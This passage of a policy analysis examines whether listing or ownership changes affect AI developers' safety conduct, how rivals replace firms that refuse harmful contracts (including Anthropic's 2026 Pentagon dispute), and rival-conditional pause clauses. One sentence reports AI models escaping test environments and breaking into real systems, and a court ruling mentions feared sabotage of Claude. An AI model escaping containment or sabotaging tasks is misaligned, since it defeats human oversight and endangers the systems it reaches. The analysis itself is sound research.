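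The index does not cover MiniMax, so the evidence that MiniMax lacked a framework applies only to its time as a private company and does not show what changed after January 2026. Neither developer has a public record that would allow a before-and-after comparison of whether it held back models.

### How investors reacted to safety news

Anthropic's shares opened roughly 7% higher after it announced the delay. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*, cites Reuters figures showing a rise of about 8%, to $98.85, in early trading. The rise added more than $100 billion to the company's value, which suggests that shareholders don't always punish a developer for delaying a product.

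But the announcement may not have caused the rise. The shares had dropped below their $83 offer price the week before and recovered to about $91.50 before Amodei's essay appeared, so the price was already volatile. Rumors had also spread over the weekend that Anthropic had used AI to make a breakthrough in defeating encryption. Some experts dismissed the rumors as exaggerated, but investors may have taken them as a sign of progress.

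Amodei also used the essay to propose laws that would slow every frontier developer, which could protect Anthropic from losing ground to less cautious rivals. Anthropic's shares had traded for only six days before then, too few for the kind of comparison King made in the boycott research.

Investors also bought shares in companies that had just faced public criticism over safety. SpaceX completed its offering three days after Kim sued. Anthropic raised $26 billion in a private sale on top of its public offering, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026), soon after the Center for AI Safety's coalition criticized it. Both companies still raised record sums, though the criticism may have lowered the price a little.

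In February 2026, Anthropic weakened its promise to pause, and private investors showed no obvious concern. The company was worth $380 billion that month and reportedly $965 billion by late May. Growth on this scale would hide even a large penalty for weaker commitments. OpenAI had no public share price in July, so investors' reaction to the Hugging Face intrusion can't be measured that way.

### Developers that kept the same owners

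Comparing a developer's conduct before and after a change of ownership shows the effect of ownership only if nothing else important changed at the same time. As a rough check, the table shows how developers that kept their owners were graded in the two most recent editions of the AI Safety Index.

| Company | Change of owner between editions | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| xAI | Bought by SpaceX | D | F |
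| Z.ai | Listed | D | D− |
| Anthropic | None | C+ | C+ |
| OpenAI | None | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | None | C | C |
| Meta | None | D | D+ |
| Alibaba Cloud | None | D− | D− |
| DeepSeek | None | D | F |

Both companies that changed owners, xAI and Z.ai, received lower grades, but so did two of the six that did not. If the four lower grades had been distributed at random among the eight companies, xAI and Z.ai would both have received one about 21% of the time. DeepSeek fell from a D to an F under the same owner. OpenAI, which had restructured shortly before the winter edition, may hardly have changed, because its new score was only 0.02 points short of a C+.

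The institute also added two indicators to the summer edition of the index, one on how companies respond to major safety incidents and one on military uses of AI. A company could therefore receive a lower grade without behaving any worse.

In June 2026, days after Anthropic released its Fable 5 model, the US Commerce Department ordered the company to suspend it, citing national security. Parekh reports that the government kept Anthropic's best models off the market for twenty days and then restricted OpenAI's as well. Both companies were still private, so a developer that became more cautious afterward may have been responding to officials rather than to a change of ownership.

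Johnson describes how, over the summer, models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta escaped their test environments and some broke into real systems. In July, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the US government to help develop ways to slow automated AI development. The signatories included Amodei and OpenAI's head of safety, according to Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. Staff and executives at companies with more than one kind of ownership were raising these concerns publicly.

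Some of Anthropic's later measures also had political backing. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) notes that a White House accord had recommended industry-wide steps similar to placing evaluators inside companies. Anthropic's own evaluators come from METR, the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. Amodei, the chief executive, had already called for slower progress in *We Must Pace the Frontier* in September, two months before the listing. The November delay may simply have been part of a plan already under way.

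Preparing for a listing can also change a company's behavior beforehand, which makes it harder to compare its conduct before and after. A company might ease its safeguards to increase sales before an offering, then restore them once it has the money. It would appear to become safer after listing, even though the listing had caused both changes. Anthropic eased some safeguards in September and announced new restrictions in November, which would fit this explanation but would fit equally well if it had first corrected excessive refusals and then responded to greater dangers.

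### What a fair test would need by the end of 2027

By the end of 2027, Z.ai and MiniMax will have been listed for almost two years, SpaceX for eighteen months and Anthropic for thirteen. OpenAI will have been listed for at least six months if it goes public in the first half of that year, as it plans. The Future of Life Institute publishes its index twice a year, so three more editions should appear by then.

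A fair test would compare the newly listed developers' improvement with that of the other companies. In June 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Z.ai averaged about 1.6 on the index, and the other five companies averaged 1.0. If the first group rises to 2.0 by the end of 2027 and the second to 1.3, the estimated effect of listing would be 0.1 points, which is the first group's gain of 0.4 minus the second group's gain of 0.3. Z.ai's baseline should be its winter 2025 score, because it had already listed by June 2026.

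With only nine companies, the result would have to be very consistent to mean much. If the four newly listed developers all improved more than the other five, the odds of that happening by chance alone would be about one in 126. If OpenAI remained private and the other three all improved more than the remaining six, the odds would be about one in 84. Even then, these companies chose to list, and whatever led them to do so might also explain the improvement.

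Evaluators who work inside companies could report on the hidden precautions that published scores don't cover, if they reported the same facts about listed and unlisted developers. They could report how many days testers had with each model before its release, and whether the company protected its weights as promised. They could also report when Anthropic first used each new model for capabilities research, which would show whether it had kept to the 14-day wait.

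Researchers would also need a record of staff who left or sued after raising concerns, and dated copies of every safety framework so that they could see whether a company had dropped a promise without announcing it. They would have to add MiniMax to the index, ideally with a score reconstructed from what it had published before January 2026.

The most informative cases will be those where caution costs a company revenue. Anthropic could face one in January 2027, when it decides whether to begin the postponed training run. If a rival has just released a better model and Anthropic still extends the delay because its safeguards are not ready, that would be much stronger evidence of restraint than the original six-week delay. Starting the run in January would prove little unless the evaluators inside the company had reported that the safeguards fell short.

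## Who takes over when a leading firm withdraws

A developer may have to turn customers away or leave a market to keep a safety promise. Whether this reduces harm depends on what the customers do next. They may go without or turn to an entrant, a firm that takes up business another has refused or left. This replacement, called substitution, can cancel the benefit of the promise even if the first firm keeps it perfectly.

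Suppose a leading firm does Q units of business and each unit causes harm h, so total harm is Qh. The firm leaves, and entrants take up a share s of its business with harm k per unit. Total harm is now sQk, which is less than Qh only if:

s < h/k

Suppose Q is 100, h is 1 and k is 1.5, so entrants cause 50% more harm per unit than the leader. The leader's departure then reduces harm only if entrants take less than two-thirds of its business. If they take half, harm falls from 100 to 75. If they take 80%, harm rises to 120, even though customers buy less than before. If entrants are as careful as the leader, its departure cannot increase harm, but harm stays at 100 if they take all of its business.

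The share of lost supply that other firms replace, s, depends on how easily customers can do without the product and how easily other suppliers can expand. When a firm leaves a competitive market, the price rises until supply and demand match again. If a given price rise leads other suppliers to offer four more units and customers to buy one fewer, the suppliers replace four of every five lost units, and s is 0.8. If they offer only one more unit at that price, s is 0.5. An army that considers a product essential will hardly cut back, so s will be close to 1 if another firm can and will supply it.

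The leader may also be able to stay and become more careful. If it cut its harm per unit to 0.7, total harm would be 70, compared with 75 if it left and entrants took half the business. This works only if the customer accepts the stronger safeguards.

Ownership matters if the firms that leave face more reputational pressure than the firms that replace them. Listed companies might give up harmful business, and private ones might take it over. The listed companies would then appear to have kept their promises, but the public would be no safer.

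### Where polluting plants go

The strongest evidence of this pattern comes from American factories. Duchin, Gao and Xu (2025), in *Sustainability or Greenwashing*, found that firms responded to environmental pressure by selling polluting plants to buyers who faced weaker pressure, and that pollution did not fall afterward. The effect sizes are in an earlier draft (Duchin, Gao and Xu, 2022) and may differ slightly from the published figures.

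The researchers compiled data on 888 sales between 2000 and 2020, covering 1,105 plants that reported to the Toxics Release Inventory. They left out deals in which the buyer or seller was a bank, an investment fund or a private equity firm. The study therefore covers only sales between industrial companies and can't show what private equity buyers do with polluting plants.

For each chemical at each sold plant, Duchin and colleagues compared the change in releases after the sale with the change at plants that kept their owners. They measured both the pounds released and the pounds relative to production, since a new owner could cut pollution by making less. The estimated changes in both measures were positive but statistically indistinguishable from zero, and weighting the chemicals by toxicity never produced a significant fall. The buyers' and sellers' other plants did not become cleaner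 either.

Bad publicity seems to have prompted many of the sales. A listed company was about 1.3 percentage points more likely to sell a polluting plant in the year of a publicly reported environmental incident or the year after, which roughly doubled the usual rate. Such incidents did not make companies more likely to sell other assets. Companies also tended to sell their dirtiest plants.

Buyers of polluting plants were 7.9 percentage points more likely than sellers to be private, 5.1 points more likely to have no environmental, social and governance (ESG) rating, and 4.8 points more likely to have had no recent environmental incident. These differences did not appear in sales of non-polluting assets. But the shift toward private owners was modest, with about eight more plants per 100 sales moving from listed to private owners than the reverse.

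The sellers gained from these deals. Their environmental ratings rose by about a quarter of a standard deviation, and they became four to seven percentage points less likely to face an EPA enforcement action. Their shares rose by 1.6% to 1.8% more than expected around the announcement. Many also kept access to the plant's output, because they tended to sell to firms they already had a supply relationship or joint venture with. Qiping Xu, one of the researchers, described such a sale to Moist (2025, *The Pollution Shell Game*) as a "cosmetic" redrawing of the firm's boundary.

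In the earlier arithmetic, s was close to 1 and k was about equal to h. The buyers faced less pressure, yet the plants did not become measurably dirtier under their ownership. This is evidence that leaving a harmful business may achieve nothing, but not that leaving makes matters worse.

The comparison with AI also has an important limit. A factory changes hands with its machinery and workers, and the study does not count plants that owners closed under pressure, so it was bound to find nearly complete replacement. A developer that refuses a contract keeps its model, and the customer must find another developer whose model is good enough. The closest parallel in AI would be a developer that sold a controversial product line to a less visible company.

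### Police facial recognition

Three listed companies stopped or limited sales of facial recognition within four days in June 2020, after a Minneapolis police officer killed George Floyd. IBM told Congress that it no longer offered general-purpose facial recognition. Amazon suspended police use of its Rekognition software for a year and later extended the suspension indefinitely. Microsoft said it would not sell the technology to American police departments until a federal law regulated it.

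Other companies already dominated this business, so they quickly replaced the three that withdrew. The dominant suppliers included NEC, which is listed in Tokyo, and Idemia, a French company controlled by the private equity firm Advent International. Clearview AI, a venture-backed start-up, was also growing quickly. It said that more than 600 agencies had started using its product by January 2020, and put the number at about 2,400 that August. Much of this growth probably came before the three companies withdrew, and nobody appears to have measured how much police work moved between suppliers.

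At least one customer, the sheriff's office in Washington County, Oregon, suspended its use of facial recognition after Amazon's announcement. The office was Amazon's best-known police customer. In that county, s was zero, at least at first.

Whether the remaining suppliers were worse depends on the harm. Clearview had copied billions of photographs from social media and other websites without the consent of the people in them, while Amazon's customer in Oregon searched its own collection of jail photographs, so k was probably larger than h for privacy. For false matches, k may have been smaller than h. Researchers had found that IBM's, Microsoft's and Amazon's software was much worse at classifying darker-skinned women's faces than lighter-skinned men's, but in a 2019 US government test, one of NEC's search algorithms showed no detectable difference in false matches between demographic groups.

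Good test results did not prevent serious mistakes. In January 2020 Detroit police wrongly arrested Robert Williams after a search with software that used algorithms from NEC and another supplier. The arrest shows that the suppliers that stayed in the market could also do harm, although it came five months before IBM, Amazon and Microsoft acted and so could not have resulted from their decisions.

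The pledges also left the companies room to return. In 2023 IBM signed a contract worth about £55 million to build a biometrics system for Britain's Home Office, including facial matching for police. IBM said this was consistent with its 2020 position because the system was not for mass surveillance. The contract could be read as breaking the pledge, or as permitted because the pledge covered only "general-purpose" facial recognition.

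### Google and Project Maven

Google gave up its contract for Project Maven in 2018 because of pressure from its staff. The Pentagon had started the project the year before to find people, vehicles and other objects in drone footage automatically. Thousands of employees signed a letter against Google's involvement, and about a dozen resigned. In June, Google said it would not renew the contract, which ran until March 2019. It then published principles that ruled out AI for weapons.

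The project continued without Google. By December 2019, news outlets were reporting that Palantir, a data-analysis company, had taken over Google's work. Palantir was then venture-backed and did not list its shares until September 2020. Later reports named Amazon and Microsoft as subcontractors, so listed companies also helped replace Google. Palantir adopted no public limit comparable to Google's, and its chief executive, Alex Karp, criticized technology companies that refused military work.

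The program also grew after Google's refusal. Google had told its staff that the contract was worth $9 million. In 2024 Palantir won a Maven contract worth up to $480 million, and the Pentagon raised the limit to about $1.3 billion the following year. The arithmetic above holds Q fixed, so it doesn't account for this growth in total business.

Google later reversed its position. It removed the ban on weapons from its principles in February 2025, and in April 2026 it agreed to let the Pentagon use its Gemini models on classified systems. Employees objected again, but Google told them in a memo that it "proudly" works with the military. Fortune (2026) points out that, unlike in 2018, Google could now argue that other companies had accepted such terms too.

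The company has turned down some military work. According to Tom's Hardware, it withdrew in February 2026, after an internal ethics review, from a $100 million Pentagon contest to develop voice-controlled drone swarms.

Google was publicly traded and controlled by its founders in both 2018 and 2026, so its ownership cannot explain why it left classified military work and then returned. More likely explanations are that its rivals had become willing to do the work, its employees had lost influence, and the government had begun to punish refusal.

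### Anthropic's refusal in 2026

By 2026 Anthropic was supplying the program Google had left. Its Claude models ran inside the Maven Smart System, Palantir's platform for sorting and analyzing intelligence. According to The Intercept (2026), Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI had each signed a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million in July 2025.

Anthropic's terms barred the military from using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts, according to the chronology in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). On February 24 he gave Anthropic three days to accept, and the company refused on February 26.

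xAI had already agreed to "all lawful uses" on February 23. OpenAI reached its own agreement on February 27, hours after the government moved against Anthropic. In early March Hegseth formally declared Claude a supply-chain risk, and the department ordered its removal within 180 days.

Unlike Google, Anthropic did not withdraw voluntarily. It wanted to keep both the customer and its two restrictions, but the customer wanted the model without them. Its refusal to drop them is still one of the clearest cases of an AI developer giving up a lot to keep a published limit. Anthropic was venture-backed at the time, nine months before its listing.

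The Pentagon signed new suppliers quickly but took much longer to replace Claude. On September 10, Emil Michael, the department's technology chief, said that about 90% of the classified work had moved and that the Maven work had moved "months ago" (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). The department had planned to finish by the end of August, but Claude was built into so many systems that the department kept using it until about the start of October (정, 2026, *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출*, citing BBC coverage).

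Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, said that replacing Anthropic's AI had no operational impact (Stan, 2026, *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*). Michael told reporters that Maven users preferred newer versions of ChatGPT to Claude and found xAI's Grok much faster. Both men had reason to play down any difficulties, since Palantir sells Maven to the Pentagon and Michael was defending the department's decision.

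### Who the new suppliers were

On May 1 the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies to put AI on its classified networks (Washington Technology, *Pentagon makes agreements with 8 companies to add AI to classified networks*, 2026). The table sorts the companies by their ownership on that date.

| Ownership on May 1, 2026 | Companies |
|---|---|
| Listed, founder-controlled | Google |
| Listed, no founder with a majority of votes | Amazon, Microsoft, Nvidia, Oracle |
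| Private, founder-controlled | SpaceX, which owned xAI |
| Private, controlled by a nonprofit | OpenAI |
| Private, venture-backed | Reflection |

Five of the eight companies were publicly traded, and a sixth, SpaceX, went public six weeks later. Only Reflection, a start-up founded in 2024, was little known. Some of the companies mainly provide computing power or chips, so not all directly replaced Claude. But this is nearly the reverse of what happened with polluting plants. A private company gave up the business, and most of the companies that took it were larger, better known and more exposed to stock-market investors.

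OpenAI, the best-known replacement, came under public pressure. Users protested against its agreement and pushed Claude past ChatGPT to first place in Apple's App Store. The Decoder reports that OpenAI responded by publishing details of the contract and taking questions from the public. A lesser-known supplier might have been able to ignore the protests.

### Whether the new terms were weaker

In *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), OpenAI claims that its agreement has "more guardrails than any previous agreement for classified AI deployments", including Anthropic's. OpenAI lists three prohibited uses: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scores. The first two match Anthropic's restrictions.

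The company also describes how it would enforce these limits. Its models run only in the cloud, so the Pentagon cannot install them on a drone. OpenAI controls the filters that block forbidden requests, and its security-cleared staff help oversee the work. If these measures work, k is smaller than h, and even complete replacement reduces harm. For instance, with k at 0.8 and s at 1, total harm falls from 100 to 80.

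The contract is less strict than the list of prohibited uses suggests. It allows "all lawful purposes", and it bars the models from independently directing autonomous weapons only where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. OpenAI replies that the contract refers to the rules as they stood at signing, so a later change in policy would not loosen the limits. It also says that autonomous weapons could not depend on a model in the cloud.

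Surveillance raised a similar problem. Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital-rights group, told Fortune (2026) that American agencies can legally buy personal data from brokers. By using AI to analyze enough of it, they could in effect carry out mass surveillance without breaking the law. On March 2 OpenAI and the Pentagon added a clause against deliberately tracking Americans, including with purchased data. Tech Policy Press credits OpenAI for publishing the addition but asks what counts as "mass domestic surveillance" and which forms of it the company thinks are legal.

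The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) reports that a contract document released under a freedom-of-information lawsuit called for OpenAI models with "minimal refusal rates". A government lawyer first confirmed that this was the signed version, then withdrew the confirmation. OpenAI and the Pentagon both say it was a draft and that the final contract doesn't contain the phrase. The government blacked out the corresponding section of the February 27 agreement, so outsiders cannot check this claim.

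Google reportedly accepted weaker terms than OpenAI. Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026) reports that Google agreed to adjust its safety settings at the government's request, while OpenAI says it keeps full discretion over its own. Google's contract says its AI should not be used for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but gives the company no right to veto lawful government decisions. The Next Web's *Google signs classified AI deal with the Pentagon* cautions that Google has not confirmed its terms and that the central phrase came from one anonymous source. However, a source also confirmed the "all lawful use" wording to Axios.

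One careful entrant may therefore not be enough. Suppose OpenAI took half of Anthropic's work with k at 0.8, and Google took the other half with k at 1.5. The average k would be 1.15, so total harm would rise from 100 to 115. These values are invented, and the real ones are unknown. *Letter to DoD re AI contracts* (2026), published in July by Senator Warren's office, criticizes the Pentagon for releasing no meaningful information about the limits in its contracts.

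### What the courts decided

The Pentagon labeled Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws, so the company challenged the label in two courts. In August, Judge Rita Lin in California ruled that the Pentagon had illegally punished Anthropic for its criticism. Huamani (2026) reports in *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* that Lin found no articulable basis for believing Anthropic would sabotage its model.

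On September 25, a federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., reached the opposite result under the other law by a vote of two to one. The majority held that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" Anthropic might alter Claude so it would not perform tasks the department considered authorized, according to Huamani (2026), in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*. The ruling lets the Pentagon bar Claude from its systems and from contractors' work for it. Anthropic asked for a rehearing on October 13. Five weeks later, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably grant one.

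Neither ruling changed who supplied the Pentagon. The department continued to remove Claude after losing in August, and had moved nearly all the work before it won in September. But the rulings could affect the next developer that considers refusing. If officials can exclude a company from defense work because it insists on its own limits, a developer that refuses stands to lose more than one contract. Other suppliers will then be more willing to accept the government's terms, which raises s.

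The Pentagon is also reducing its reliance on any single model. Michael told reporters that relying on one had been a mistake regardless of any dispute, and that the department's first priority was to have several. Replacing Claude took about seven months because it was deeply embedded. If a developer refuses in 2027, the Pentagon may already have two or three alternatives running.

### Replies to the substitution argument

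A company that wants to keep a profitable contract has a reason to say that someone else would do the work if it refused. The claim is hard to disprove because nobody can see what would have happened, but there are several reasons to doubt that it is always true.

Entrants may need time to replace the leader. In the example where they take 80% of the business and cause 50% more harm per unit, harm rises from 100 to 120 if they start at once. A six-month gap would reduce their average share over two years to 60% and total harm to 90. Leaving would reduce harm over those two years if the gap lasted more than four months, though the benefit shrinks over a longer period.

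The Pentagon case shows that a slow replacement may not leave the customer without AI. The department kept using Claude while it moved to other models, so the military still had AI during those seven months. A developer gains time by refusing only if it can also switch off the service, or if it refuses before the customer comes to depend on it.

The replacement may also be less capable. This could reduce harm, because a customer can do less with a weaker tool, or increase it, because the tool makes more mistakes. The evidence from the Pentagon is thin. One official told Vincent that work that took 20 minutes with Claude at home took four hours on government systems. But the official blamed missing features, such as the ability to build AI agents, rather than the quality of the new models.

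A public refusal can improve the terms that other companies accept. Anthropic's dispute drew attention to surveillance and autonomous weapons before OpenAI's agreement became public, and users' anger encouraged OpenAI to explain its limits in detail. If such attention lowers k from 1.5 to 1.1 and other companies replace 80% of the business, total harm is 88 instead of 120. The effect did not clearly extend to Google, whose reported terms two months later were looser.

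Withdrawals can also encourage governments to pass laws that bind every supplier. Amazon said in 2020 that its one-year pause might give Congress time to regulate facial recognition, and Microsoft said it would return only if a federal law passed, but Congress passed none. Boston and Portland, Oregon, banned city use of the technology later that year, and Maine restricted it statewide in 2021. However, San Francisco had passed a ban in 2019, so the movement for such laws began before the companies acted. Congress had made little progress on military AI by late April 2026, two months after Anthropic's refusal.

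Some philosophers object to the argument. In 1973 Bernard Williams described George, an unemployed chemist who is offered a job developing chemical and biological weapons. George opposes such weapons, but if he refuses, the job will go to someone who will pursue the research more eagerly. If only the consequences count, George should accept. Williams argued that this leaves out George's integrity, because people have a special responsibility for their own actions, not only for how the world turns out.

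This reasoning applies less easily to a company, which has no conscience, than to the people who run it or work there. The Google employees who resigned over Maven could reasonably say that they had refused to take part, even though the project went on. A promise can also create its own obligation. If customers or staff chose a developer because it had promised not to allow a certain use, breaking the promise wrongs them, even if a rival would have allowed the same use.

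The substitution argument can also be self-defeating when several companies rely on it. Suppose five developers can supply a dangerous service, and each would prefer that nobody did. Each reasons that the other four would replace it, so all five agree to supply it. Each is right that refusing alone would change little, but if all five refused, the customer could not get the service.

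## Promises that depend on what rivals do

A developer that expects rivals to take its customers during a pause may promise to pause only if those rivals also pause. A rival-conditional clause is a term in a safety framework that lets a developer relax a safeguard if competitors lack it.

In the earlier example, testing that cost $50 million was worthwhile only if exposure would cost more than $500 million. Suppose testing costs $50 million when rivals delay their models too. If they release on schedule and some customers switch permanently, it might cost $200 million, and exposure would have to cost more than $2 billion to justify testing. A clause that makes the promise depend on what rivals do also makes exposure less costly, because a developer that uses the clause can say it kept its word.

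### Anthropic's terms

Anthropic's original 2023 policy required it to temporarily stop training more powerful models if their abilities outstripped its safety procedures, according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the commitment covered releases as well as training.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), in force from that May, required stricter safeguards for models with certain dangerous capabilities, such as being able to significantly help someone with basic scientific training make a biological weapon. If Anthropic couldn't add them immediately, it would use temporary measures that gave the same protection. If those were also inadequate, it would withdraw the model from customers or delete its weights, depending on which safeguard was missing. It would also pause training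 on any model at least as capable until its security was good enough.

Even this promise had an exception, in a footnote. Anthropic might lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a danger threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards. The company reasoned that its own model would then add little to the total risk. If it did so, it would acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to act.

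Anthropic rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy* on February 24, 2026. The new version separates what the company will do alone from its recommendations for the whole industry, and Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally." Alone, it will maintain its existing protections against chemical and biological misuse, publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months, and set public safety goals that it does not consider hard commitments.

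Anthropic still promises to delay "highly capable" models, roughly those that could double the pace of AI progress, in two situations. The first is when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, and this delay lasts only as long as Anthropic's lead. The second is when it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to having one, can argue convincingly that catastrophic risk is contained. Anthropic must then be at least as careful as those competitors. Neither promise applies if even one competitor that has such a model, or is close to having one, cannot make that argument.

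Another clause could raise standards. If a competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to do so, though it won't necessarily delay a model.

In April Anthropic clarified that it remained free to pause in any circumstances (Anthropic, 2026). By July its *Responsible Scaling Policy* added that the company "would strongly consider pausing" in cases beyond those listed (version 3.4, 2026). Every developer is free to pause, so these additions express an intention rather than a commitment. Anthropic used this freedom on November 30, 2026, when it announced the six-week delay to its next training run.

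### OpenAI's terms

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) set two limits that did not depend on competitors. The company rated each model's risk, after safeguards, as low, medium, high or critical. It would release a model only if the risk was medium or lower, and develop it further only if the risk was high or lower.

In April 2025 the company replaced these limits. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires a model with high capability in a dangerous area to have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm before release. A model with critical capability needs them during development too. OpenAI can lower the required safeguards if it rigorously confirms that another developer has produced a model with high or critical capability without comparable safeguards, and judges that lowering its own would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce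 the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

Even if OpenAI never uses this clause, rivals can affect the company's decisions. When its safety advisers judge whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, they also consider how much risk other companies' models already pose.

Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew immediate criticism. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical review, concludes that the framework "isn't much of a commitment", partly because of how it handles the level of assurance. OpenAI later published a separate framework for complying with Californian and European law, but said the Preparedness Framework was still the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

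### All four developers compared

The table adds Google DeepMind and Meta. For these two companies, the descriptions of promises and terms about rivals are general background, while the last column relies on the Future of Life Institute.

| Developer | Earlier promise | What depends on rivals | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Pause training and withdraw models if required safeguards were not ready | Any promised delay of a highly capable model | A designated safety officer approves training and release; the board approves policy changes after consulting the trust |
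| OpenAI | Release at medium risk or lower; continue development at high risk or lower | How strong its safeguards must be | The chief executive or a designee; the board can reverse the decision |
| Google DeepMind | In 2024, hold back a model that reached a danger threshold before safeguards were ready, or take extra protective steps | Since February 2025, whether it adopts the framework's measures at all | No clearly identified body can halt a release independently of executives |
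| Meta | In February 2025, stop developing a model that posed a critical risk | Whether a risk counts as critical, because the model must "uniquely" enable a catastrophe | The framework gives the board no power over releases |

Meta's promise depended on rivals from the start. If a competitor's model already made an attack possible, Meta's model would no longer be the only one that did.

The Future of Life Institute's 2026 AI Safety Index reported that all four developers had "weakened or voided" pledges to pause unilaterally. Its reviewers judged that Google DeepMind had effectively voided its earlier pause commitments and that Meta had also retreated. They objected to OpenAI's clause about competitors and to Anthropic's decision to replace a commitment to pause with a conditional one. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* points out that the institute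 and several reviewers are known for their concern about advanced AI. But anyone can confirm the changes at Anthropic and OpenAI by comparing the old and new documents.

In most cases, the executives who would benefit from loosening a safeguard also judge whether rivals' behavior justifies doing so. OpenAI's leaders can decide without their safety advisory group, as they could in 2023. Anthropic admits that it will often lack enough information about competitors and will have to use its judgment. Since April 2026, Anthropic's trust has been able to request an outside review of the company's risk reports, but for changes to the policy itself, the company only consults the trust.

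### Why the developers changed their promises

Anthropic's main argument is that pausing alone could make the world less safe, because the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that one executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". The chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both recently suggested that no company could slow down alone without regulation. But Anthropic acknowledged that the situation it feared had not yet arisen.

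Anthropic (2026) also gave reasons unrelated to competitors' conduct when it announced the new policy. It said that tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a danger threshold. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing did not prove that the risk was high. Longer laboratory studies finished only after more powerful models had appeared. Anthropic added that governments had acted more slowly than it had hoped.

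Some of the strictest safeguards may be impossible for one company to achieve. Anthropic cites a report by the research organization RAND, which found that security strong enough to stop the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible". A company that promised to pause until such security existed could have to stop indefinitely. Anthropic could have defined the future safeguards loosely enough to meet them easily, but decided that this would defeat the policy's purpose.

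### The case against conditional promises

A promise that lapses when a rival is careless binds a developer least in a close race, when the promise matters most because the temptation to skip precautions is strongest. A developer with a long lead has time to wait. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, complains that Anthropic is no longer committed to withholding a potentially unsafe model if someone else releases one first. He asks why anyone else should make that commitment if Anthropic cannot.

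Anthropic's condition also becomes harder to meet as the number of competitors grows. Suppose it has five close rivals, and each independently has a 90% chance of being able to show that its model is safe. All five will succeed only 59% of the time. In the other 41%, at least one rival fails and Anthropic has no duty to match the careful ones.

The argument that one more risky model adds little danger is stronger for misuse than for loss of control. A criminal who wants help with a weapon can choose the least protected model, so improving the safeguards on another model may achieve little. But each new risky model adds another chance that a model will escape its developer's control. If two models each have an independent 5% chance of causing a disaster, the chance that at least one of them does is 9.75%, almost twice the risk from one.

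Defenders of conditional promises can reply that an unconditional promise may fail under the same pressure. If a developer would abandon its pause as soon as a rival moved ahead, stating that condition in advance gives the public and governments a more accurate idea of what to expect. This is a good reason to state the condition, but stating it does not make the promise more protective.

### When a conditional promise can work

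Suppose two developers, A and B, each have a risky model and must choose between waiting until it is safer and releasing it now. In the table, higher numbers are better, and A's result comes first.

| | B waits | B releases |
|---|---|---|
| **A waits** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A releases** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Each developer does better by releasing, whatever the other does. If B waits, A gets 4 by releasing and 3 by waiting. If B releases, A gets 1 by releasing and 0 by waiting. But if both release, each gets 1, when each could have had 3 if both had waited. This is a prisoner's dilemma.

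In this case, a conditional promise produces cooperation that an unconditional one cannot. If A promises to wait no matter what, B will release and get 4 while A gets nothing. But if A promises to wait only as long as B does, and B believes it, B can get 4 only until A releases too. After that, each gets 1, whereas each gets 3 if both wait, so B waits.

This works only if A would really keep waiting while B did, even though it could gain by releasing. A must also notice quickly if B cheats. Suppose the results in the table build up evenly over a year, and A discovers B's release and responds after a fraction f of that year. B's average result is then:

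4f + 1(1 − f) = 1 + 3f

This exceeds 3 when f is more than two-thirds. B will therefore wait only if it expects A to respond within eight months.

The outcome also depends on what each promise requires when neither developer can see the other's actions. If both have a clause like OpenAI's, each keeps its safeguards unless it confirms that the other has dropped theirs. Neither can confirm this, so both wait and get 3, although one could cheat secretly. If both have a clause like Anthropic's, and neither is clearly ahead, each must delay only if it has strong evidence that the other is careful. Neither has that evidence, so both may release and get 1 without breaking their promises.

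OpenAI's clause has a different weakness, which is that one careless rival could let OpenAI lower its safeguards a long way. If OpenAI and a careful competitor both had safeguards rated 80 out of 100, neither would give the other a reason to relax. But if a third developer released a dangerous model with safeguards rated 10, OpenAI could drop to 11 and still meet the requirement to remain more protective than that developer. The clause's only other limit on such a drop is that OpenAI must judge that the overall risk would not meaningfully increase. Stelling and colleagues warn that several developers measure risk relative to their competitors, which could weaken standards across the industry over time.

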